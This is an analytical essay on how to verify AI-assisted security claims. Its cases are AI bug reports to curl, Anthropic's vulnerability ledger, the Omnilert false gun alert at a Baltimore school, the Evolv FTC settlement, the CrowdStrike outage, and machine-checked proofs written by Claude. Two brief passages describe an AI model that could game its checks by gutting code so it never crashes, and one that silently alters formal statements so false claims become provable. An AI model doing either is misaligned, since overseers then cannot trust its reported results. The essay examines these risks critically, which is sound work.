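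That interim count spread more widely than the final one. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that curl had decided 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, cites this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's published accuracy. At most four of the 45 reports were wrong about the existence of a bug, though readers could easily conclude from VulnCheck's figure that all 19 were false.

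### What a clean scan proves

A scan that finds nothing is much harder to check than one that reports a flaw. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote on the social network Mastodon that Anthropic's Mythos model could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The next day he posted a new score of zero reports from Mythos and 29 from AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits.

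Both posts appear in Fort (2026), *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort, who works for AISLE, sums up the comparison as "six to zero" because six of the 29 reports became published vulnerabilities within days. All six were of low severity. Stenberg's release notes for curl 8.22.0, which fixed all six, list ten vulnerabilities, three of which were already known on 24 August.

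The score is a poor way to rank the tools. On 15 September, three weeks after the clean scan, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw far worse than AISLE's six. It let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file with curl. Stenberg rated its severity high, a level curl had used only twice since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities. The clean scan by Anthropic's model had missed the flaw, unless it entered the code after 24 August.

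In May, Mythos produced five findings in curl, and the maintainers confirmed one of them. Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* that curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June, one of them 25 years old.

A hypothetical case shows how little a clean scan may change. Suppose a maintainer expects the code to contain six unknown flaws, and a tool finds 30% of the flaws in code like this. If the tool finds nothing, the number still expected is

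6 × (1 − 0.3) = 4.2

This assumes that flaws occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The tool would find 1.8 flaws on average, but finding none would not be very surprising, since the probability of that is e^−1.8, or 17%. If it finds none, the probability that the code has no flaws is e^−4.2, or 1.5%.

A clean scan is more informative when the maintainer is less sure how many flaws the code has. Suppose the code is equally likely to have two flaws or ten, so the expected number is again six. The tool would miss both flaws 49% of the time (0.7²) if there were two, and miss all ten 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰) if there were ten. A clean result is therefore strong evidence that the code has two flaws, and the expected number drops to about 2.4.

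A second clean scan helps only if the second tool can find flaws that the first one misses. In the Poisson example, an independent tool with the same 30% recall would lower the expected number of remaining flaws from 4.2 to 2.9, while a tool that always missed the same flaws would leave it at 4.2. Two models trained on similar code and descriptions of past vulnerabilities probably fall in between.

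A maintainer therefore needs to know a tool's recall, and benchmarks are likely to overstate it for a project like curl. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models now find over 85% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test. With a recall of 85%, a clean scan would leave an average of 0.9 of the six flaws and a 41% chance that none remained. But the flaws still in curl are those that years of human reviews, automated tests and earlier AI scans missed, so the next scan will probably find a smaller share of them. Even in the simple example, a tool would need a recall of about 99% before a clean result justified 95% confidence that no flaws remained. Unlike a search, machine-checked proofs can rule out certain kinds of flaw altogether.

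### Judging a report by its source or its evidence

When the invented reports were at their worst, Stenberg tried to filter them by source. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes three attempts. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough.

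Even with a perfect AI detector, rejecting all AI-assisted reports would have removed real vulnerabilities along with the slop. In his letter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of the week's six reports were clearly slop, but that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. By October 2026, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, so AI use could not distinguish good reports from bad ones.

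Stenberg advises reporters to supply evidence instead, above all a reproducer, which is a program that demonstrates the flaw. Maintainers can run it to check whether curl crashes or leaks data, so it makes a flaw report verifiable, as screenshots did for the university assistant's findings. Invented debugger output can look convincing, but it will not make a real program crash. Writing a reproducer used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

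A working reproducer proves that a behaviour occurs under certain conditions. It does not prove that the behaviour is wrong, since the documentation may describe it or warn against causing it. It also does not show that anyone would encounter those conditions. Many AI reports rely on combinations of curl options that real applications are unlikely to use, or describe a failure so constant that any developer would notice it at once.

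Maintainers also have to judge severity separately. The high-severity flaw from September came with a complete reproducer, which Stenberg praised. But an attacker would need a victim to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and would have to know the victim's processor type and memory layout. A failed attempt would most likely only crash the program. The team therefore rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical". The reproducer showed that an attack was possible, and the maintainers relied on their knowledge of how people use curl to judge how likely it was to succeed.

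AI tools are still weak at this last step. Stenberg says they are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at rating severity, as are human reporters. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a VulnCheck researcher, compares severity ratings for flaws that Anthropic's Claude models found in other projects. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

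A source's record is still useful for deciding which report to read first, because a team with ten new reports a day can't examine them all at once. But the record has to be about the same kind of claim the team is judging. OSS Scanner's results at curl are a good reason to expect its next report to describe a real bug, but they give little reason to expect that the bug will need urgent attention.

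### Who pays for the checking

Evidence is useful only if someone examines it, and that person is rarely the one who ran the scan. Stenberg's slides quote Contrast Security, a security vendor, on an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour. Checking a finding would therefore cost about $36, roughly 400 times the nine cents it cost to produce. Contrast has an interest in making unfiltered scans look wasteful, but even if checking cost only 40 times as much, one person with a cheap tool could overwhelm a volunteer team.

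curl's November batch was expensive in the same way. If each report took only two hours, the 45 reports cost the maintainers 90 hours, in return for five minor vulnerabilities and 36 bugs that no user had complained about. The reports were also far too long for Stenberg's liking, and most of the fixes still took human effort. He wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

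However, curl had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought other people with similar tools would otherwise have found the same problems and reported them separately. One batch from one sender may be easier to handle than 45 reports from strangers, with duplicates.

Anthropic pays for the computing behind OSS Scanner. For many of its other reports, it also pays outside security firms to check the findings first, but OSS Scanner skips that check for projects that ask to receive everything at once. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl enrolled just after its maintainers had said publicly that they were overloaded.

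Stenberg's guidelines would shift some of the work back to the reporter. He asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, a reproducer, a suggested patch and the earliest affected version. He argues that someone who cannot explain the flaw in a few sentences has not understood it well enough to report it.

### More findings than anyone can check

The same shortage of attention affects hundreds of other projects. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's count from the ledger of 2 November, which marked 217 vulnerabilities as fixed and listed another 4,866 that Anthropic had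 reported to maintainers.

Poireault compares the 217 fixes with a total of 37,966 findings and gives a share of less than 0.5% (it is nearly 0.6%). Either figure is too harsh. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the larger number as every crash or suspected vulnerability that its models produced, before anyone had checked it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that the 217 are only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside it counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched:

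| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because 3,225 skipped the outside review and went directly to maintainers. But the gap between finding and fixing is large however the reports are counted, as about 12% of the reported findings have a patch.

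The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2% covers only the 17% of findings that they reviewed. They gave priority to findings rated high or critical, so the sample is not random and the rate may not apply to the remaining candidates. The rate also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, so it is closer in meaning to the 91% of curl's reports that found a real problem than to the 11% that found a vulnerability. VulnCheck therefore compared two different claims when it used curl's rejections to challenge the rate.

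The firms have not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. Maintainers received 3,225 findings directly and have judged some of them, but for most of the candidates, nobody outside Anthropic has established whether the models were right. Running the models again would add candidates without making the existing ones more trustworthy. That requires checking them, and Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace. It also says it has confirmed many bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

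Delays also make correct findings less useful. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Even when a patch is available, users aren't protected until they install it.

VulnCheck says that Anthropic's total of findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629. Even at this faster rate, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the 4,458 reported findings still open. Many of these may never need a patch, since they include false positives and bugs too minor to matter, but a maintainer has to read each report to find out.

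Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service that checks every finding and attaches evidence before sending it to a maintainer. He says it has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. He attributes the high rate to the checking, which takes time and so limits how many findings he can send. But he is promoting his own service, and a small number of reports is easier for any project to handle.

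## A school gun detector that flagged a bag of crisps

A false alert from a school gun detector can bring armed police to a child, a more serious harm than the hours of work curl's maintainers lose to false vulnerability reports. On 20 October 2025, a camera system made by the Virginia company Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. School safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later and pointed guns at Allen, because the principal had not noticed the cancellation and passed on the original alert.

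### From the camera to the police

Omnilert's software searches images from a school's existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, when a possible gun scores above a threshold, the company's monitoring staff review the alert before it goes to the school. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

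That evening, the alert took this path:

| Time | Who or what | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Camera and software | Flagged an object in Allen's hand as a possible gun |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | Forwarded the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police department facilitator | Cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | Principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
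| After 7:17 p.m. | School's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | First patrol officer | Arrived at the school |

The police department had therefore taken part in the decision to cancel, yet its officers responded to the call. The district says they were answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". By then, a program's guess about an object had become a report about a person, and the officers could not have learned from that description that three people had already rejected the guess.

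The local broadcaster WMAR quoted an interview in which Allen said that about eight police cars arrived (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). He told The Baltimore Banner that officers handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car, searched him and found only the crisp packet. In a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them.

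### How accurate was the software?

An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and, in a November 2025 report, attributed the alert mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported. He was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket.

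The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would therefore reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

The students' lawsuit describes this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the finding, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Low precision is also expected because guns are very rare in schools. Low precision is tolerable if an alert takes only a few seconds of somebody's attention.

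According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. One such mistake is little evidence that the software is poorly calibrated, since even well-calibrated scores of 90% are wrong one time in ten. But if the forwarded alerts usually have scores that high, the software is badly overconfident, unless most of those alerts show replica guns.

None of these figures shows how many guns the system misses. Antioch High School in Nashville also used Omnilert, and in January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a student there. A student injured in the attack alleges in a lawsuit that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting began. No court has ruled on that claim.

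The inspector general found no racial bias in the Kenwood alert, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use information about a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't settle the question, because software that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if skin tone affects how clearly an object stands out. Comparing false-alert rates between groups of students would test this. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which testing the software cannot answer.

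### Did human review make the system safe?

Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This is a fair description of the software's job, but people reviewed the alert and police still held a student at gunpoint. Human review prevents harm only if four conditions hold:

- The reviewer has time to decide before anyone acts.
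- The reviewer sees the evidence as well as the tool's verdict.
- The reviewer has the power to stop the action.
- The decision reaches everyone who might act.

Omnilert's reviewers could have stopped the alert but forwarded it. The lawsuit calls this a missed error, although forwarding an ambiguous image may be right when the next reviewer can examine it within a minute. The district's safety staff had enough time and evidence, and they made the correct decision. They could not fully stop the response, because cancelling an alert in Omnilert's system did not prevent a principal from contacting a police officer. The fourth condition clearly failed, because their decision did not reach the principal in time.

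The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal may therefore have missed the cancellation by examining the image closely, as a good reviewer should. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

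Automation bias may also have played a part, since an alert about a gun encourages people to see one in a blurry image. But the missing information would have mattered even to someone who reasoned perfectly. Suppose 1% of forwarded alerts show a real threat, and the safety staff judge 95% of both real and false alerts correctly. The chance that a cancelled alert is real is then

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.05%

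or about one in 1,900. A principal who has not seen the cancellation would put the chance at 1%, about 19 times too high.

The alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, which made this kind of mistake more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and starting a police response, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. With five recipients, it would be 5%. But fewer recipients would also mean fewer chances to catch a real gun that the safety staff had wrongly dismissed, so the best number depends on how often that happens.

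### What changed afterwards

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. The district said it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove this. It accepted the recommendations and retrained all administrators in November 2025. The police department reminded school officers of its after-hours procedures.

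Using the app addresses the Kenwood failure most directly, provided that the cancellation stays visible when someone enlarges the image. Training is a weaker safeguard because people have to remember a procedure during a rare and frightening event. The inspector general also identified that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, and neither measure solves that problem.

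The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes a more direct solution in *Omnilert Litigation*. It recommends that police dispatch systems record cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. Designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation. At Kenwood, these measures could have stopped the police response even after the principal's mistake, as long as the caller told the dispatcher that the report came from Omnilert.

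In November 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. They searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline (2025), which relied on a local television report. This was a false alarm, but it may not have been a failure of review. If the image looked like a gun, calling the police could have been the right decision.

The four students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The district has also defended the system. Its joint statement with the police includes a county councilman's claim that the two agencies had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped to prevent "bad outcomes", but describes none of them.

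### When the person harmed is not the user

In a SOC, false positives usually affect the team that uses the detector, mainly by wasting its time. Analysts can look up the evidence, learn which alerts to doubt and ask for a different tool. If the tool wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, someone can reconnect it.

Allen could do none of this. He had not chosen the system and did not know that it had flagged him. Police showed him the image only after they had handcuffed and searched him, and he disagreed that it looked like a gun. He has since started therapy and avoids the benches where he had been sitting. His friends were in an even weaker position, since the alert was about an object in Allen's hand and not about them.

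For Mayer and colleagues, the party that trusts also accepts being vulnerable. At Kenwood, the district chose to trust the tool, but the students were exposed to its false alerts. Even officials who know exactly how accurate the detector is may rely on it too much because they don't consider harm to other people.

Counting the harm to students can greatly raise the threshold for calling the police. Suppose that failing to respond to a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as the police time wasted on a needless call. Under the cost rule, the threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so an alert with a 1% chance of being real justifies a call. If the harm to students makes a needless call 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 5%, and the same alert justifies only a closer look. These ratios are invented, and a district might reasonably choose others, but it cannot set a sensible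 threshold without putting some value on the harm to students.

People outside the school system also need a way to find its errors, because students never see most of the alerts about them. The figures on Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County became public because people complained and the inspector general investigated. The Lawyers' Committee wants schools to publish errors and outcomes routinely.

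### Evolv and the claim to detect all weapons

School districts often have little evidence beyond the seller's claims when they decide whether to buy a detector. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the Massachusetts company Evolv of making false claims about its walk-through Express scanners, which it had marketed as an AI-powered alternative to metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states were using the scanners.

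According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, that they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and that they would cut labour costs by 70%. Detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless items amounts to perfect recall with no false positives. A buyer should be suspicious of that combination, because higher recall normally comes with more false alarms.

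The complaint gives an example of this trade-off. In October 2022, the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that a person then used to stab a student. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement does not say 50% of what. If half of all alarms were false, the other half would have found real weapons, which is hard to believe in a school. More likely, about half of the people or bags passing through set off a false alarm, in which case 1,000 students would cause around 500 needless checks each morning. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

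The FTC also alleged that Evolv was misleading when it insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the agency called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

The proposed settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, speed, labour costs, test results or use of AI. It also required Evolv to tell certain schools that they could cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. All five commissioners voted for the action, although one of them, Holyoak (2024), objected to the right to cancel. Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that Evolv denied wrongdoing. The case was settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

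The settlement restricts what Evolv can claim but does not require its scanners to reach any particular accuracy. A district deciding whether to rely on them still has to measure missed weapons and false alarms at the same sensitivity setting, with the bags its own students carry. Even then, the result would apply only when people go through the scanner and staff respond properly to its alarms. Education Week (2026) describes two shootings at one Dallas school that had ordinary metal detectors. In April 2024, a student walked through them and later shot a classmate, which school police blamed on "human error". A year later, a student opened a locked side door for another student, who then shot and injured four people.

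## What tests, staged releases, proofs and law can assure in advance

A school can test a weapons scanner with the bags its own students carry. But vendors of security software keep changing the product after buyers have tested it. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update had passed CrowdStrike's own checks, and the program that received it had passed Microsoft's certification tests.

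The update that day was a configuration file, a type of file that CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as separate from the product's AI detection, so no AI model failed. The case is still relevant to AI because customers had let a security tool with deep access to their computers change its own behaviour without their approval. They give an AI tool the same authority when its vendor can remotely replace the model, its instructions or its detection rules.

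### How a missing value crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors each protected computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there can stop the whole machine, whereas one in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of the sensor's code, and between versions it sends out small files of detection rules so that sensors can recognise new attacks. In February 2024, version 7.11 added a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 values that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

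For months this did no harm, because every rule accepted any 21st value and the sensor never tried to read one. One of the new rules in the July update required a particular 21st value. To check for it, the sensor read past the end of its list of 20, treated what it found there as a memory address and tried to read from that address, which crashed Windows.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

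- CrowdStrike's validator compared the new rules with the template's definition. Both had 21 values, so the rules passed.
- The 12 automated test cases accepted anything as the 21st value.
- A stress test of the template used a special test rule, which did not expose the fault either.
- Earlier rules had worked on customers' computers, but none of them examined the 21st value.
- Microsoft's certification covered the sensor with the rule files that existed on the certification date.

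All five checks passed, but none of them made the sensor read a 21st value, so repeating them a thousand times would not have revealed this fault. Five passes would be strong evidence if each check had an independent 90% chance of catching a fault, because only one fault in 100,000 would then get past all five.

The update reached customers everywhere because CrowdStrike did not release rule files in stages. Millions of Windows devices crashed (The Hacker News, 2024). Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Linux and macOS computers did not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not start normally, and technicians had to delete the file by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

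### Staged release, rollback and limits on privilege

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if the earlier machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to one machine in a thousand, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The size of the first group of machines to receive an update determines which faults it is likely to reveal. If a fault affects a share q of machines, the probability that a group of n machines shows no sign of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 8,500 machines, that probability is 0.02% for a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, but 92% for a fault that affects one in 100,000. The vendor therefore has to keep checking for faults as the update reaches later groups.

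A staged release also works only if the vendor monitors the right signals. Crashes are obvious, and CrowdStrike's new process is meant to catch sudden rises in false positives too. But an update that makes a detector miss more attacks may look like an improvement, because the first customers to receive it get fewer alerts. To notice the problem, the vendor would have to run known attacks against the updated machines, and this would reveal only missed attacks similar to those.

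Staging also delays the rules that vendors send out to stop new attacks, and customers in the last group wait longest for protection. A vendor will be most tempted to skip the stages in an emergency, when it has also had the least time to test.

Automatic rollback restores the previous version when an update causes trouble. It has to work on the machine itself, because a computer that cannot start cannot download a correction. If a faulty AI triage model closes 2,000 alerts before anyone notices, restoring the old model does not reopen them. The team can find and recheck those alerts only if the tool recorded which version closed each one.

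Limits on privilege reduce the harm from faults that get past every check. If a security program runs outside the kernel, Windows can keep working when the program crashes. But the program may see less and have less power to block malware. CrowdStrike points out that its kernel driver starts early enough to defend against malware that launches before ordinary programs do, and says that Windows still needs significant work before a robust security product can work without any kernel driver. Canale's limits on which alerts a model may close similarly cap the harm from a bad model without making it better.

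CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault in three ways. The corrected sensor supplies all 21 values, the software that builds it rejects a template whose value counts do not match, and the sensor checks the list's length before reading from it. The length check is the most valuable because it stops this kind of crash even if every earlier check fails.

The company also changed its general procedures. It now tests every field with a specific value, tests each new rule separately and releases rules in stages. Customers can choose when and where to install them. Two outside firms began reviewing the code. All this comes from CrowdStrike's own account, published less than three weeks after the outage.

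Microsoft's changes limit the damage from any vendor's mistake. In November 2024, it announced a recovery function that can remotely repair Windows machines that fail to start, along with plans to let security products run outside the kernel. In June 2025, it said selected security companies would get a preview of the new platform the following month. It also required vendors in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

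### What tests, trials and audits establish

A staged release provides evidence about one update. Other kinds of evidence support different claims, and they go out of date for different reasons:

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | The tool does well on a shared set of cases | New kinds of attack, a new version of the tool, or test cases that end up in its training data |
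| Trial on past alerts | The tool would have judged the organisation's own recent alerts well | Changes in the network, the attackers or the tool |
| Independent audit | Someone outside the vendor has confirmed particular claims | Changes to whatever the auditor examined |
| Staged release | The update causes no visible trouble on the first machines | The next update |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every permitted input | Changes to the code or to how other programs use it |

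Benchmarks are useful for comparing tools because every tool faces the same cases, but their precision figures rarely apply to a real network, where attacks are much less common. A tool that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases has a precision of 95% if half the cases are attacks, but only 16% if 1% are. A buyer should therefore ask for the recall and false-positive rate, and use them to calculate precision from the organisation's own base rate of attacks.

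A trial on past alerts avoids much of this problem. The team hides the outcomes of alerts it has already investigated and has the tool assess those alerts. This shows how well the tool handles routine local activity, such as the nightly backups that one manager's language model kept flagging as suspicious.

The record of outcomes is itself imperfect, though. Suppose analysts found 20 attacks among 1,000 alerts and missed another five. A perfect tool would flag all 25, but scoring it against that record would count five of its correct verdicts as false positives. A specialist should therefore re-examine the alerts where the tool's verdict differs from the record.

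Hindsight can also make the tool look too good. A web domain that no scanner flagged on the day of an attack may be on every blocklist six months later. If the tool looks it up during the trial, it gets information that was not available at the time. To prevent this, the team can either save the original lookup results for the trial or run the tool on new alerts, hiding its verdicts from the analysts until they have made their own decisions.

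Most organisations also have too few confirmed attacks to measure recall precisely. If a tool catches all 20 attacks in a trial, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. To show that recall is at least 95%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. A benchmark can supply many more attacks, so it gives a more precise estimate for general cases, while a trial reveals local problems.

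Both kinds of result become less useful when attackers change their methods, as the newer attacks in Canale's simulation showed. Teams therefore need to repeat their trials with recent attacks and after each update.

Independent auditors can examine source code, training data and internal test results that a buyer never sees. How much they add depends on what the vendor asked them to examine, and often on who pays them. An audit of one version can go out of date within days, but an audit of the vendor's release process lasts longer if the vendor keeps following that process. Before July 2024, an auditor who asked how CrowdStrike tested and released its rule files might have found that it did not release them in stages, even without knowing about the 21st value.

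### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Such a proof can cover every input the program might receive, while tests examine only some of them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

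A short argument can cover unlimited cases. Suppose a loop reads the items in a list of length n. It starts at position 0, moves forward one position after each read and stops when it reaches position n. Every position it reads is at least 0 and less than n, so it never reads outside the list, whatever n is. Real programs need far longer arguments, which is why the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years to verify.

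Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the new proofs work:

1. The researchers start with a fuzz test, a small program that many open-source projects already have. It passes random data to a library to see whether the library crashes.
2. They combine the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Added checks make the program crash if it uses memory incorrectly.
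3. Software automatically turns the program into a mathematical statement that it will never crash. The statement relies on formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.
4. Claude writes a proof of the statement in the language of Rocq, a proof checker.
5. Rocq accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules.

When Claude found a real bug, it changed the library's code and proved the statement for the new version. It could have cheated by changing a library so much that the library did nothing and so never crashed. The researchers discouraged this by penalising changes, and they recorded and audited every change.

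The project covered 239 fuzz tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs apply to every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Nobody has to read them all, which would be impossible for any one person.

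### Why the proof's author need not be trusted

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, however the factors were found. A proof checker similarly tests each step of a long argument against fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

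This is the strongest form of verifiability. At the university SOC, a screenshot let an analyst confirm one finding, but the analyst still had to judge whether the conclusion followed. A proof checker also confirms that the conclusion follows. Users can then rely on the result without trusting Claude, though they still have to trust the statement that was proved, the description of the computer and the checker.

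### What a user still has to trust

The most important part of a proof is the statement it proves. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up library that reads data in pieces. Suppose the library holds 64 bytes and a program requests 40 bytes twice. The second request should return the remaining 24, but the library tries to return 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The library's fuzz test requests data only once, so a proof that the test never crashes would be correct but miss the bug.

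Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with programs that make every permitted sequence of requests, and they have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs for these programs would establish much more, but they would be harder to write because they would have to cover request sequences of any length.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how much the choice of statement to prove can matter. The sensor read past the end of a list, which is the kind of error that these proofs rule out. An attempt to prove that the sensor would never do this with any rule file the validator accepted would have failed and revealed the missing value. But if the statement had included the assumption used in the tests, that rules always accept anything as the 21st value, the proof could have succeeded and the computers would still have crashed.

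Models can also change a statement without flagging the change. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example that starts from the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI tool translated the claim into formal language but added the condition that x is a whole number, zero or greater. No such number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

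Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the studies they cite support their concern. In one, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The checker could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. The 123-library project avoids this problem because software, not Claude, produces each statement from the fuzz test. However, the fuzz test may not cover what users care about, since a library that never crashes can still give a wrong answer.

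Some of the project's other proofs cover more than crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published specification. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. Nobody can prove that a formal description matches what people mean by "Python", so the researchers had to test it by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

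The description of the computer also has limits. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V processors, and assume the hardware works correctly. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and a proof about the RISC-V version of a program does not automatically apply to the version for those processors. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a similar proof for one Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs. The CrowdStrike sensor ran inside the Windows kernel, where many things happen at once, so a complete proof about it would need a much broader description of the computer.

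Users also benefit from a proof only if they run the code it covers. If Claude had to fix a library before completing the proof, the guarantee does not apply to people still using the old version.

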